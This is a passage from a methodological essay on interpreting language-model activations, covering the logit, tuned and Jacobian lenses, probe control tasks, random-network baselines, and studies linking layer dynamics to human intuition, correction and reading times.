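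A readout can justify investigating a run without justifying the claim that the process occurred in it, because the claim requires a higher probability. In the example at the start of this section, the signature appears in about 58 of 1,000 runs, including 8 of the 10 that involve the process. An investigator who checks those 58 will find a real case about once in every seven checks, compared with once in every hundred when choosing runs at random. This is worthwhile if a check takes little effort and finding a real case is important. But a claim that the process occurred in all 58 runs would be wrong for about 50 of them.

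Raising the probability from 14% to 95% would require further evidence with a Bayes factor of about 118. A positive result from an intervention would be enough if, among runs that already showed the signature, the intervention gave positive results in 90% of those with the process and 0.75% of those without it.

A second method of reading activations may add much less evidence than it seems to. Nanda suggests that unreliable techniques can check one another, but also notes that the Jacobian lens and the natural-language autoencoder both rely on the structure of the model's embedding space, which represents tokens as vectors. They may therefore make some of the same mistakes. If two methods each have a Bayes factor of 16 and their errors are independent, agreement between them raises the probability of a claim from 1% to 72%. If the second method always gives the same answer as the first,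 the probability rises only to 14%, the same as with the first method alone.

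## Patterns that come from the decoder rather than the model

A lens can produce patterns that don't come from the model. Chance hits in a large search vary from one set of prompts to the next, but a lens distorts readouts in much the same way on every prompt. Its errors can therefore recur when the experiment is repeated on new prompts, and be mistaken for findings about the model. The logit lens, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens distort readouts in different ways, and each can also hide a step that the model took.

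### How the logit lens can hide an early step

The logit lens reads every layer as if it used the final layer's coordinates. In the toy model with three words, the activation after layer 1 was (3, 2, 0), in the order "spider", "legs", "eight". Suppose a second model stores the same information after layer 1 in the order "eight", "spider", "legs", so its activation is (0, 3, 2). Layer 2 then adds (1, −3, 2), and the final activation is (1, 0, 4), as in the first model. The logit lens still reads the layer 1 entries in the original order, so it gives "legs" a probability of 0.54, "eight" 0.33 and "spider" 0.13. A reader would think that the model had not yet identified the animal, although "spider" is its strongest concept at that layer.

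In real models, mismatched coordinates more often produce nonsense, which a reader can mistake for a lack of reasoning. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines why a model sometimes uses a word it was told not to use. In layers 0 to 21 of a 28-layer model, the logit lens gave the forbidden word a probability near zero in every condition, and the paper concludes that the model had not yet "decided" on any token.

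The readouts do not support that conclusion, because those layers may represent the word in coordinates that the logit lens cannot read. Even with a perfect lens, the conclusion would be uncertain, because a probability near zero covers a wide range of ranks. In a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the average probability is 0.002%, so a word at 0.1% has 50 times the average probability but looks like zero on a graph that runs from 0 to 1. The paper's results for the last few layers are more reliable, since the lens reproduces the model's output at the final layer. There, the instruction reduced the word's probability from 0.93 to 0.22 when the model complied, but only from 0.94 to 0.86 when it failed.

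The logit lens also favours some tokens whatever the prompt. Belrose and colleagues measured this by averaging each token's probability over a large body of text, once for the lens and once for the model's final output. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the average final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differed by 0.0068 bits. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens often just returned the input token.

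Belrose and colleagues argue that a sequence of logit-lens readouts is poor evidence of a model updating its beliefs. A rational agent cannot predict which way new evidence will move its beliefs, because if it could, it would already have adjusted them. Logit-lens readouts, however, move predictably from the words the lens favours to the words the model favours.

*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) contains a clear example of a pattern that comes from the decoder. A vision adapter converts patches of an image into inputs for a language model, and a lens can show which words the model associates with each patch. Under the logit lens, "dog" outranked "cat" on patches showing cats until about layer 45, in images that contained no dogs. Someone who looked only at these images might infer that the model first mistook the cats for dogs and then corrected itself, while images of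 dogs alone might suggest that it recognized dogs early.

To remove the bias, the paper subtracts the rate at which "dog" beats "cat" on cat patches (false alarms) from the rate on dog patches (hits). By this measure, the logit lens was unreliable before about layer 50, while the Jacobian lens distinguished dogs from cats starting at the first layer. The test used only six images of each animal, and the same advantage did not appear in three Qwen models, where the Jacobian lens discriminated weakly and the logit lens worked better in late layers.

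### How the tuned lens can skip a step

The tuned lens corrects for changes in coordinates and for average bias. But it is trained to predict the model's final output, so it can produce an answer that the model has not yet computed.

Suppose one layer adds 4 to the score for "eight" whenever the score for "spider" is above 2. In the training text, the "spider" score before this layer is always 0 or 3, the "eight" score is 0, and nothing else changes. The layer's output has an "eight" score of 0 or 4. A tuned lens that sets the "eight" score to 4/3 of the "spider" score gets both cases exactly right, so training can bring the KL divergence to zero. When the "spider" score is 3, the tuned lens gives "eight" a score of 4 and ranks it first, even though it is reading the state before the layer runs. The model identifies the spider before it produces "eight", but the tuned-lens readout doesn't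 show that order.

A derivative gives a different answer. If the "spider" score is 3, a tiny increase leaves it above the threshold, so the layer adds the same 4 to "eight" as before. If the score is 0, a tiny increase leaves it below the threshold. In both cases only "spider" changes, so the Jacobian lens ranks it first. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda argues that this is why the Jacobian lens recovers intermediate steps better than a regression, since an infinitesimal change is too small to trigger the later processing that a regression picks up. However, the derivative also fails to show that "spider" causes "eight".

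*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* shows both effects in comparisons on Claude Sonnet 4.5. To answer one prompt with "red", the model had to identify Mars first. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but fragments such as "vah" below layer 58. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward. "Mars" sometimes appeared further down its list, so a reader who looked only at the top word would have concluded that the model went straight to the answer.

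Gurnee and colleagues chose that prompt to illustrate the faults of the other lenses, but they also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, measuring how high each lens ranked the concept. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The tuned lens did worst overall and recovered almost nothing on two sets in which the next token was a full stop or a line break. A lens designed to predict the next token is unlikely to rank a concept highly in those cases.

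Tuned-lens readouts do pick up information that affects the model's output. Belrose and colleagues found the directions in the activation that most influenced the tuned lens, and removing those directions from the model also tended to have a disproportionate effect on its output. A readout of "red" at an early layer can therefore be good evidence that the activation contains something predictive of "red", even if it is poor evidence that the model has already computed the answer.

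### Common words in early layers

In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) applied the tuned lens to four open models predicting the next token of Wikipedia passages. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most common tokens made up more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens after the first layer, but only about a third of the model's final predictions. Gupta and colleagues conclude that early layers make statistical guesses, which later layers refine using the context.

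With the logit lens, by contrast, the top-ranked words in the same models' early layers came mostly from outside the thousand most common tokens. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the lens's failure to decode those layers. If the ranking were random, the top token in a vocabulary of 50,000 would be outside the most common thousand 98% of the time.

The tuned-lens pattern could also arise without any guessing by the model. Suppose an early activation gave the lens no usable information about the next token. The lens would then have to assign the same probabilities, q, at every position. If p is the model's final output at a position, the choice of q that minimizes the average of KL(p ‖ q) is

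q = average of p

The lens would give each token its average probability in the model's output, so common tokens would rank highest. If "the" had the highest average probability, at only 5%, it would still rank first at every position.

Gupta and colleagues ran two tests of whether training bias explained their result. The first compared the average probability that the tuned lens gave each token in early layers with that token's average probability in the final output. The two matched closely, whereas the logit lens gave common tokens far too little probability. This shows that the tuned lens was not inflating the probability of common tokens. But an uninformed lens would pass the same test perfectly, because it would reproduce the averages by design.

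For the second test, they retrained the tuned lens on Pythia-6.9B and cut the contribution of "the" to training by a factor of 1,000. The lens then learned from "the" about as often as from a token ranked between 101st and 1,000th in frequency. "The" was still the second most common top-ranked token in early layers, far ahead of tokens that were naturally that rare. This is good evidence that its heavy weight in training was not the only reason "the" dominated. The result is harder to interpret if the retraining skipped only positions where "the" was the expected answer, because "the" would still have received some probability as a runner-up at other positions.

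The lens is trained the same way at every layer, but common tokens dominate only in the early ones, so the pattern must reflect something about the early activations. They could lack information that the lens can use, in which case the common tokens are the lens's best prediction and not the model's.

Results from Claude Sonnet 4.5 favour this second explanation, at least for that model. In layers 0 to 33, Gurnee and colleagues found that the tuned lens's matrix left activations almost unchanged. Nearly all of the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens came from the constant vector that the tuned lens adds regardless of the prompt. Gupta and colleagues studied other models, so their early readouts may contain more information about the prompt. They could check this by training a lens that decodes only a learned constant, without the activation. If common tokens dominated its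 readouts to the same extent, their dominance would be weak evidence about how the model works, and their later replacement by more specific words could be mistaken for the model changing its mind.

### What averaging keeps in the Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens does not learn to predict the output, but it averages over many prompts and positions, and some kinds of information survive averaging better than others. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which ones. They consider nudging an activation by one unit in a direction v, which might correspond to a concept, and ask how strongly the averaged matrix J responds:

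size of Jv = a × ρ_position × ρ_context

The first factor, a, is the average size of the nudge's effect on the final activations. The second is the fraction of that size left after averaging the effects over later positions. It is 1 if the effect is the same at every position, and close to 0 if the effect keeps changing direction and cancels out. The third is the fraction left after also averaging over contexts. It is small if the same nudge has different effects in different texts. Ostrow and colleagues give the example of a prompt containing "today is opposite day", which changes how the model has to process everything after it.

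The invented values below show how a strong effect can nearly disappear from the lens.

| What the direction represents | Average effect (a) | Left after averaging over positions | Left after averaging over contexts | Response of the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of the document | 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.62 |
| Grammatical role of the next word | 4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.72 |
| Value whose use depends on a rule in the prompt | 4 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.36 |

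The topic has half the effect of the other two but produces the largest response. This helps explain why the lens showed citrus fruits when Claude concentrated on them while copying a sentence. The fruits were relevant at every position, so the lens was well suited to showing them. The lens is less able to detect a rule that applies only to the current prompt, or a result that the model uses once and then discards, and both matter a good deal for claims about reasoning.

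None of the three factors depends on how much activations vary along the direction. Suppose an activation has two features. One has a variance of 100 but no effect on later layers, and the other has a variance of 0.01 but a steady tenfold effect. The lens responds only to the second, which accounts for 0.01% of the variance. If the variances were swapped and the effects stayed the same, the lens would be identical, but the feature it responds to would account for almost all of the variance. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the lens responds to strongly can explain any share of the variance. They connect this to Gurnee and colleagues' finding that a small set of word directions never captured more than 10% of the activation variance. A table of readouts that looks complete can therefore omit most of the activation.

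Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on four open models. Directions from the Jacobian lens had larger and steadier effects than random directions, and all three factors fell steadily from the lens's strongest directions to its weakest. They also trained small transformers on sequences that depended on three hidden quantities. When the quantities differed only in how long they persisted, the lens ranked them in the predicted order in every trained copy. When they differed in how fast they changed, the ranking was correct in every copy at the first layer and in all but one at the second. The results for context were noisier. A quantity whose effects should have cancelled across contexts was much more consistent in the transformers than the theory predicted.

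The strength of a signature can also depend on how the averaging is done. Yan and colleagues built several Jacobian lenses for Qwen3-8B from the same 200 texts and counted the cells in which an expected intermediate concept reached the top ten. The standard average gave 18.7 cells per prompt across six tasks. Averaging only the 20% of position pairs with the strongest influence gave 22.1, and using only the top 1% gave 16.5. The model was the same each time, so using the cell count to measure how much it relied on a concept would have given three different answers.

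Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens can make a concept seem to form later than it does. Its readouts for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the layers, and the approximation errors that Yan and colleagues measured in Qwen3-8B were also largest in the early layers. A concept that first appears in the middle-layer readouts may have formed there, or it may have formed earlier, where the lens was too inaccurate to show it.

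### A small test on GPT-2

In the GPT-2 comparison, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all but one of the layers tested. A self-described beginner ran the test, using code written by AI. It recorded how highly each lens ranked the token that the model went on to predict, for 60 prompts. The one exception was a layer of GPT-2 medium, where the Jacobian lens did only slightly better. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, the Jacobian lens typically ranked the token in the thousands, while the logit lens ranked it between 1st and 43rd. The Jacobian lens was first fitted on only 30 texts, but refitting it on 150 made little difference. It also did worse at predicting each of the next five tokens, which should have suited it better because it averages over future positions.

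These scores are weaker evidence against the Jacobian lens than they seem. Gurnee and colleagues also found that it was the worst of the three lenses at matching Claude's next-token predictions. They regard this as an advantage because the lens is meant to reveal intermediate concepts, which the GPT-2 test did not measure. The test also covered only two small models from one family on which the logit lens works unusually well. Still, it shows that results from Claude may not carry over to small models.

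Lenses can rank a token highly for reasons unrelated to the prompt. In GPT-2, the final normalization adds a constant that gives each token a fixed bonus under both the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The bonus had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency, so it tends to raise the rank of common words. Removing it made both lenses much worse. At the first layer, the typical rank of the predicted token fell from 43rd to 910th under the logit lens and from 2,759th to 40,992nd under the Jacobian lens. The logit lens still performed better at every layer.

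The Jacobian lens then seemed to improve when the test kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J, winning at 7 of the 11 layers of GPT-2 small. But inspecting the output, rather than just the scores, showed that only nine different tokens ever ranked first across all 60 prompts, and they were filler such as commas and spaces. A lens that always returns common tokens will often predict the next token correctly, so it can score well without reading anything specific to the prompt.

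### Control tasks and probe selectivity

Researchers who train probes have faced a similar question for longer. A powerful probe may be accurate because the activations contain the relevant information in an easily extracted form, or because the probe has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to tell the difference in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*.

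Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one random tag for all its occurrences, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. The model could not have learned these tags, so a probe could get them right only by memorizing which word had which tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

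| Probe | ELMo layer | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Probe selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 points |

On ELMo's layer 1, the neural network probe was slightly more accurate than the linear probe at identifying parts of speech, but it learned random tags almost as well. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's accuracy. The linear probe is more accurate on layer 1 but more selective on layer 2, so accuracy alone is a poor guide to which layer represents parts of speech more clearly.

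Probe selectivity compares one decoder's accuracy on a real task and a control task, which helps to show whether the decoder is reading the activation or memorizing. Signature selectivity compares how often a readout appears in runs where a process occurs and runs where it does not. A probe can have high probe selectivity but no signature selectivity. Suppose a probe for "spider" has 95% accuracy on the real task and 50% on a control task, a probe selectivity of 45 points. If the probe detects "spider" in 90% of runs in which the model reasons in two steps and also in 90% of runs in which the model recalls a memorized answer, the Bayes factor for two-step reasoning is 1, so detecting "spider" does not help to distinguish the two processes.

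Belrose and colleagues had Hewitt and Liang's concern in mind when they trained the tuned lens to match the model's own output, so training does not reward the lens for learning more than the model has learned. However, an early layer's lens can still predict what the model computes in later layers.

A control task for the tuned lens could follow the part-of-speech example. Researchers would assign each input token a fixed random target token, so that the target after "webs" might always be "carpet". They would match the frequency of each target to its frequency in the model's real output. They would then train a lens of the same form to predict the targets, and subtract its accuracy from the ordinary tuned lens's accuracy at predicting the model's output. If the difference were small, much of the tuned lens's apparent success could come from memorizing associations with the current token.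 The logit lens needs no such control because it has no trained parameters of its own.

A tuned lens could pass the control and still skip steps. An early activation about Mars really does predict the later answer "red", so a lens that uses this link would pass the control and still rank "red" above "Mars".

### Random networks

Researchers can also test a probe by keeping the labels and replacing the model with one whose weights are random, whereas a control task keeps the model and changes the labels. Méloux and colleagues did this in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* with the randomized BERT whose activations seemed to track the sentiment of film reviews. A simple probe on the same network also predicted the sentiment better than chance. This is possible because a random network scrambles its input but keeps traces of words such as "excellent", which the probe can learn to use.

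Méloux and colleagues turn this into a test. A researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B random networks, then counts how many of the random networks score at least as well as the trained one:

p = (1 + number of random networks that match or beat the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual 5% threshold.

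For film reviews, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing. None did significantly better than probes on 20 random versions of the network, although the later layers showed an upward trend. For parts of speech, only probes on the trained network's middle layers did significantly better than those on the random versions. A third experiment used the small model Pythia-160m to predict the locations of named places. Its random versions had randomized layers but kept the trained word embeddings, which already contained some geographical information. The final layers of the trained model still did better than the random ones.

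If researchers randomize the whole model, a lens could pass the test just because the trained model's embeddings relate similar words to one another. The test is harder if they keep the trained embeddings and unembedding and randomize only the layers between them, because any words the lens can recover from the input alone will also appear in the random version.

Méloux and colleagues call the elimination of such false discoveries "a very low bar". Passing shows that training affected the result, but the model may still not use the decoded information, and several incompatible explanations of its behaviour may all pass. For a claim about a type of reasoning, the main weakness is that the test compares the trained model with a random network, when the relevant alternative is that the trained model reached its answer another way. Suppose the spider signature appears in 80% of runs in which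 a trained model reasons in two steps, 70% of runs in which it recalls a memorized answer, and 1% of runs of a random network. The signature is then 80 times as likely under two-step reasoning as in a random network, but only about 1.1 times as likely as under recall.

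## Early wrong answers as a sign of two-stage reasoning

Many people asked for the capital of Illinois first think of Chicago, the state's largest city, and some then remember that the capital is Springfield. Dual-process theories in psychology hold that fast, intuitive thinking supplies the first answer and that slower, more deliberate thinking can check and replace it. Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans discussed dual processes in reasoning in 1974, and Daniel Kahneman later popularized the idea.

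Lens readouts sometimes show a similar sequence, with "Chicago" ranked above "Springfield" in the middle layers and below it by the final layer. This change in ranking counts as an intuition and its correction only if the model has a second process that responds to the first answer.

### Items with and without a tempting answer

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Linking forward-pass dynamics in Transformers and real-time human processing*, looked for this signature in 18 language models from six families. The models ranged in size from GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to a version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion. All were base models, without the later training that turns a model into a chatbot.

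The models completed prompts in five text domains. In each domain, some items had a tempting wrong answer and others did not.

| Domain | Example of a tempting item | Right answer | Tempting answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling capitals | "The capital of Illinois is" | Springfield | Chicago |
| Recognizing capitals | The same prompt, after a sentence that names both cities | Springfield | Chicago |
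| Animal categories | "A whale is a type of" | mammal | fish |
| Gender bias | "The nurse is somebody's grandfather. The nurse is a" | man | woman |
| Syllogisms | A valid argument with an unbelievable conclusion | valid | invalid |

The capitals task had 42 items with a tempting wrong answer and 20 without. The animal task had 6 unusual members of a category, such as the whale, and 13 typical ones, such as the salmon. The syllogisms included 48 whose validity conflicted with what people believe about the world and 48 in which the two agreed.

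The main strength of the design is that it compares items that have a tempting wrong answer with items that don't. A single table in which "Chicago" overtakes "Springfield" and then falls behind might reflect something that happens on every prompt. If this pattern is more common on items with a tempting answer, the tempting answer probably contributes to it.

### Change of mind and time to decision

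At each layer, Hu and colleagues used the logit lens to compare the probabilities of the two answers:

log-odds = log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

The log-odds are positive when the right answer is more likely than the wrong one and negative when it is less likely. "Change of mind" is how far the log-odds swing from the wrong answer towards the right one over the layers. "Time to decision" is the earliest layer after which the preference between the two answers stays the same.

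Suppose a model with six layers gives these log-odds for Springfield over Chicago (the numbers are invented):

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −1 | −3 | −2 | −0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The log-odds use natural logarithms, so "Chicago" is about 20 times as probable as "Springfield" at layer 2, and "Springfield" is about 7 times as probable as "Chicago" at layer 6. The log-odds rise by 5 between their lowest point and the final layer. The time to decision is layer 5, because "Springfield" leads from that layer onward.

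Suppose the last two values were −0.4 and −0.2 instead. The log-odds would still rise by 2.8 from their lowest point, but "Chicago" would remain more likely than the right answer throughout. A positive change-of-mind score therefore doesn't guarantee that the right answer ever became the more likely one.

The log-odds also leave out every other word in the vocabulary. At layer 2, the probabilities might be 0.02% for "Chicago" and 0.001% for "Springfield". The log-odds would be −3 even though neither city was near the top of the list, so it would be odd to call "Chicago" the model's first answer. A claim about a first intuition should report the tempting answer's rank as well as its lead over the right one.

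Hu and colleagues also scored each answer by its first token alone, so if a model's vocabulary splits "Springfield" into "Spring" and "field", the measures track only "Spring".

### What Hu and colleagues found

Both measures were generally higher on items with a tempting answer, but in the gender-bias and syllogism tasks, change of mind was no higher on those items. Mid-size models showed the most change of mind, whether or not the item had a tempting answer.

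An earlier version of the paper, which tested three Llama-2 models, describes the average pattern across layers. In the capitals task, the tempting but incorrect city led in the intermediate layers, and later layers raised the correct one. The animal task showed less competition, but its averages included the 13 typical animals, for which the wrong category is not very tempting.

The paper's claims are weaker than "models correct their intuitions". The earlier version calls the capitals results consistent with a sort of two-stage reasoning. The abstract of a later version, *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes* (2025), says that models "appear to initially favor" the wrong answer in cases where people would feel conflict, and that larger models do not always show more human-like patterns. Both versions' claims could be true without a separate process that detects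 an error and fixes it.

### Three rival explanations

At least three other explanations could account for an early lead for "Chicago". The word may be common. The logit lens may decode the early layers inaccurately. Or the model may add up evidence over many layers, with the evidence for Chicago arriving sooner. Further tests would help distinguish these explanations.

| Test | Intuition, then correction | Common word | Accumulated evidence |
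|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of Illinois is" | "Chicago" leads early | "Chicago" leads early | "Chicago" leads early |
| "The capital of Ohio is", comparing the same two words | Little or no early lead | "Chicago" leads early | Little or no early lead |
| "The capital of Nebraska is" (Lincoln, with Omaha as the tempting answer) | "Omaha" leads early | "Lincoln" leads throughout | "Omaha" leads early |
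| Fall in log-odds when researchers disable later layers | Much larger on tempting items | About the same on all items | About the same on all items |

A misreading lens makes no fixed prediction for these tests. It would show up as results that change when researchers use a different lens.

Word frequency could explain an early wrong answer. In the capitals task, the tempting answer is usually the largest city in the state or country, so its name tends to be common. Lenses can rank common words highly in early layers whatever the prompt, which would give "Chicago" a lead even if the model did not tend to associate it with being a capital.

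This explanation fits the two exceptions in the results, the gender-bias and syllogism tasks, where tempting items did not raise change of mind. In both tasks, the possible answers are the same words on tempting and ordinary items ("man" and "woman", or "valid" and "invalid"), so a fixed preference for one word would largely cancel out of the comparison. The evidence is only suggestive, because these two tasks also rely less on recalled facts than the others do. Word frequency also does not easily explain time to decision, which did not show the same two exceptions.

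The earlier version of the paper came close to testing this directly. In it, Hu and colleagues recorded how strongly the models preferred each city after the words "The capital", before the prompt named a state. They plotted these control values but left them out of their statistical analyses. Suppose the log-odds at some layer were −3 after the full Illinois prompt and −2.5 after the control. The rest of the prompt, including Illinois, would then account for only −0.5. The Ohio prompt would be a stricter control because it asks the same question about another state.

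**Lens mismatch.** The logit lens can produce a false correction, as it did with the pictures of cats, and a similar error could inflate the change-of-mind score here. The mid-size models support this suspicion, since their high scores on items without a tempting answer must have another cause. It might be the way the lens reads those models, or some feature of how they process every prompt. The difference in score between tempting and ordinary items within one model is therefore the informative measure, not the score alone.

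Hu and colleagues compared the logit lens with the tuned lens on models that already had a tuned lens. The two lenses gave largely similar results for how well layerwise measures predicted human behaviour. But the researchers did not check whether "Chicago" still led in the early layers under the tuned lens, or whether items with a tempting wrong answer still produced more change of mind.

Repeating the main experiment with both the logit lens and the tuned lens would help. If the difference between the items appeared with both, a fault specific to the logit lens would be an unlikely explanation. If the difference disappeared with the tuned lens, the result would be harder to interpret, because the early lead might have been an artifact, or the tuned lens might have missed a real lead by predicting "Springfield" before the model had computed it.

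**Accumulation** is the most serious rival explanation, because under it "Chicago" does lead and the lead has to do with Illinois. Suppose the association between Illinois and Chicago contributes −3 to the log-odds of the correct answer at the first layer. All six layers, including the first, also contribute +1 each by retrieving a little more information about which city is the capital. Suppose another state is the same except that it has no prominent city competing with its capital.

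| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| State without a tempting city | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

"Chicago" leads at first and "Springfield" leads from layer 4 onward, while the other state's capital leads from the start. No layer checks or corrects anything, and the later layers do exactly the same thing for both states. We would therefore also expect accumulation to produce an early wrong lead that the correct answer later overtakes.

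Disabling layers could help distinguish accumulation from correction. In this example, disabling layers 3 to 6 lowers the final log-odds by 4 for both states, from 3 to −1 for Illinois and from 6 to 2 for the other. If those layers contained a mechanism that responds to a wrong first answer, the drop would be much larger for Illinois. Researchers would need to compare log-odds because accuracy alone would wrongly suggest a correction mechanism here, since the model would now answer "Chicago" for Illinois but still get the other state right.

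In the earlier version, Hu and colleagues passed each layer's update through the logit lens to see whether it mainly raised one answer or mainly lowered the other. They found layers that boosted an answer but none that mainly suppressed one. Dual-process accounts often suppose that people have to suppress the tempting answer, so the finding weakens that version of the two-stage claim. A second stage could still work by boosting the right answer.

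On the published evidence, early wrong answers barely help distinguish correction from accumulation (the Bayes factor is close to 1), because both accounts predict them on tempting items. They better distinguish correction from an explanation based only on word frequency, but the control prompts and items like the Nebraska one would have to confirm that.

### Late commitment as a measure of difficulty

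Time to decision suggests the broader idea that a model settles on an answer later when a problem is harder for it. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025), in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, examined a similar measure called prediction depth, the layer at which the top-ranked answer becomes the model's final answer and stops changing. They applied the tuned lens to five models on 11 multiple-choice datasets and treated wrong answers as cases where the model was uncertain.

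If prediction depth tracks difficulty, models should settle later on the answers they get wrong. They did, but only slightly. Nearly all the correlations between answering wrongly and prediction depth were positive, but most were below 0.3 and the highest was 0.48. If the depths for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width and half of the answers are wrong, a correlation of 0.3 means that a random wrong answer settles later than a random right one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

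Dual-process theory does not straightforwardly predict a positive correlation. Someone who accepts a wrong intuition without checking it answers early, while someone who corrects it reaches the right answer later. Hard questions without a tempting answer could produce the opposite pattern. The datasets mix the two kinds of question, so the weak overall correlation may hide stronger effects in opposite directions. Testing this would require labels showing which wrong answers are tempting, as in Hu and colleagues' items.

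Kim and colleagues also found that the probability of the final answer rose abruptly, at similar layers for right and wrong answers. They describe this as the point where the model seems to decide. But steady accumulation of evidence can also produce an abrupt rise in probability. If the log-odds between two answers go from −4 to −2, 0, 2 and 4 over five layers, the probability of the second answer goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Most of the rise occurs in the two middle steps, although the log-odds increase by the same amount at each step.

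The question format could also contribute. The models answered with letters such as "A" or "B", so the lens might register only the layer where a model converts its answer into a letter. That layer could be about the same for every question, even if the model worked out some answers earlier than others.

### Early layers and fast reading

Another comparison between layers and human timing concerns ordinary reading. People take longer to read words that are hard to predict, and psychologists measure unpredictability by surprisal, −log P(word | preceding words). In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) calculated surprisal from every layer of 21 models and compared it with 15 sets of human data.

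They first predicted the human response to each word from the length and frequency of that word and the two words before it, and from the surprisal of those two earlier words. They then added the word's own surprisal and measured how much the log-likelihood of the data improved. The table gives the average improvement, multiplied by 1,000, for one collection of stories read in two ways. In self-paced reading, people press a button to reveal each word. In the Maze task, they choose which of two words continues the sentence, which takes longer and requires more attention to context.

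| Layers used for surprisal | Self-paced reading | Maze task |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth | 23.6 | 1.6 |
| Second fifth | 23.8 | 4.3 |
| Third fifth | 21.2 | 8.2 |
| Fourth fifth | 13.4 | 18.2 |
| Last fifth | 7.1 | 31.8 |

The text is the same in both columns, so differences between texts cannot explain the contrast. Across the datasets, early layers tended to match self-paced reading and the time people's eyes first spend on a word. Later layers tended to match the Maze task and the N400, an electrical brain response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears.

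A gradual increase in the use of context is enough to produce the results in the table, without a quick first stage and a slow second one in either models or people. Kuribayashi and colleagues give this simpler explanation. Surprisal from early layers resembled that of a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous word alone, and the resemblance declined steadily with depth (the correlation with depth was −0.92). Later layers use more of the context. Quick reading may likewise draw on less context than the Maze task because human working memory is limited.

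The link between layers and timing also has exceptions. Kuribayashi and colleagues could not confirm it when they added other measures, such as the time people spend rereading a word. In one dataset, which layers best matched the N400 depended on the lens. The first fifth of the layers matched best under the logit lens (57.5, against 32.3 for the last fifth), but the last fifth matched best under the tuned lens (37.1, against 11.3 for the first).

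The study does show that the final layer can be a poor place to look for similarities with people. Earlier researchers, using only the final layer, had found that larger models predict reading times less well than smaller ones. When Kuribayashi and colleagues used each model's best layer instead, larger models generally did as well or better. This result is about which readouts predict human behaviour, and it holds whether or not people and models read in similar ways.

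### Why predicting human behaviour is not enough

Hu and colleagues also tested whether layerwise measures predict how difficult people find a question. For the capitals task, 56 people typed their answers while the researchers recorded response times and corrections, and another 41 chose between two cities. For the animal task, they used existing recordings of 108 people's mouse movements, which can drift towards the wrong category before ending at the right one.

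They first predicted human behaviour from the model's uncertainty and its confidence in the answers at the final layer. Adding measures from across the layers often improved the predictions. In the earlier version's Llama-2 results, the best measures also suited the task. When people had to recall a capital, the model's layerwise confidence in the right answer best predicted their accuracy. When they had to choose between two cities, measures that compared the two answers worked better.

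This pattern is harder to dismiss than a single correlation, because Hu and colleagues had predicted the change between tasks. But the human data for the capitals task cover only tempting items, so they can't show whether people experience more conflict on the items that raise change of mind in models than on ordinary ones. The regressions for that task also allowed for differences between people but not between questions. Each layerwise measure has at most 42 distinct values, one per question, so counting 56 people's responses to the same question as separate evidence can make an improvement look more certain than it is.

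Even a secure prediction would leave open whether the process is shared. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, set out the argument that researchers often use, explicitly or not:

1. If a model correlates with human data, it does what humans do.
2. The model correlates with human data.
3. Therefore, the model does what humans do.

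This argument is valid, unlike Poldrack's three-step version of reverse inference, but its first premise is wrong, and Guest and Martin think nobody really believes it. If it were true, any model that did not do what humans do would fail to correlate with human data. But some image classifiers match human judgments well on ordinary photographs, yet call a panda a gibbon after a pixel change no person would notice. Researchers respond by proposing to improve the classifier, not by denying the original correlation.

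The reverse premise, that a model should correlate with human data if it does what humans do, is more plausible. A poor correlation then counts against the model, but a good one does not establish that the model and humans use the same process. Inferring a shared process from a good correlation affirms the consequent, as does inferring reward from activity in the striatum. Guest and Martin connect this error to multiple realizability, the principle that very different mechanisms can produce the same outputs from the same inputs.

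A correlation with human data can still be evidence for a shared process, but the strength of that evidence depends on how often models without that process correlate just as well. A predictor can correlate with human data without sharing the process behind it. Kuribayashi and colleagues' baseline, for example, includes word length because longer words take longer to read, not because counting letters reproduces the way people read.

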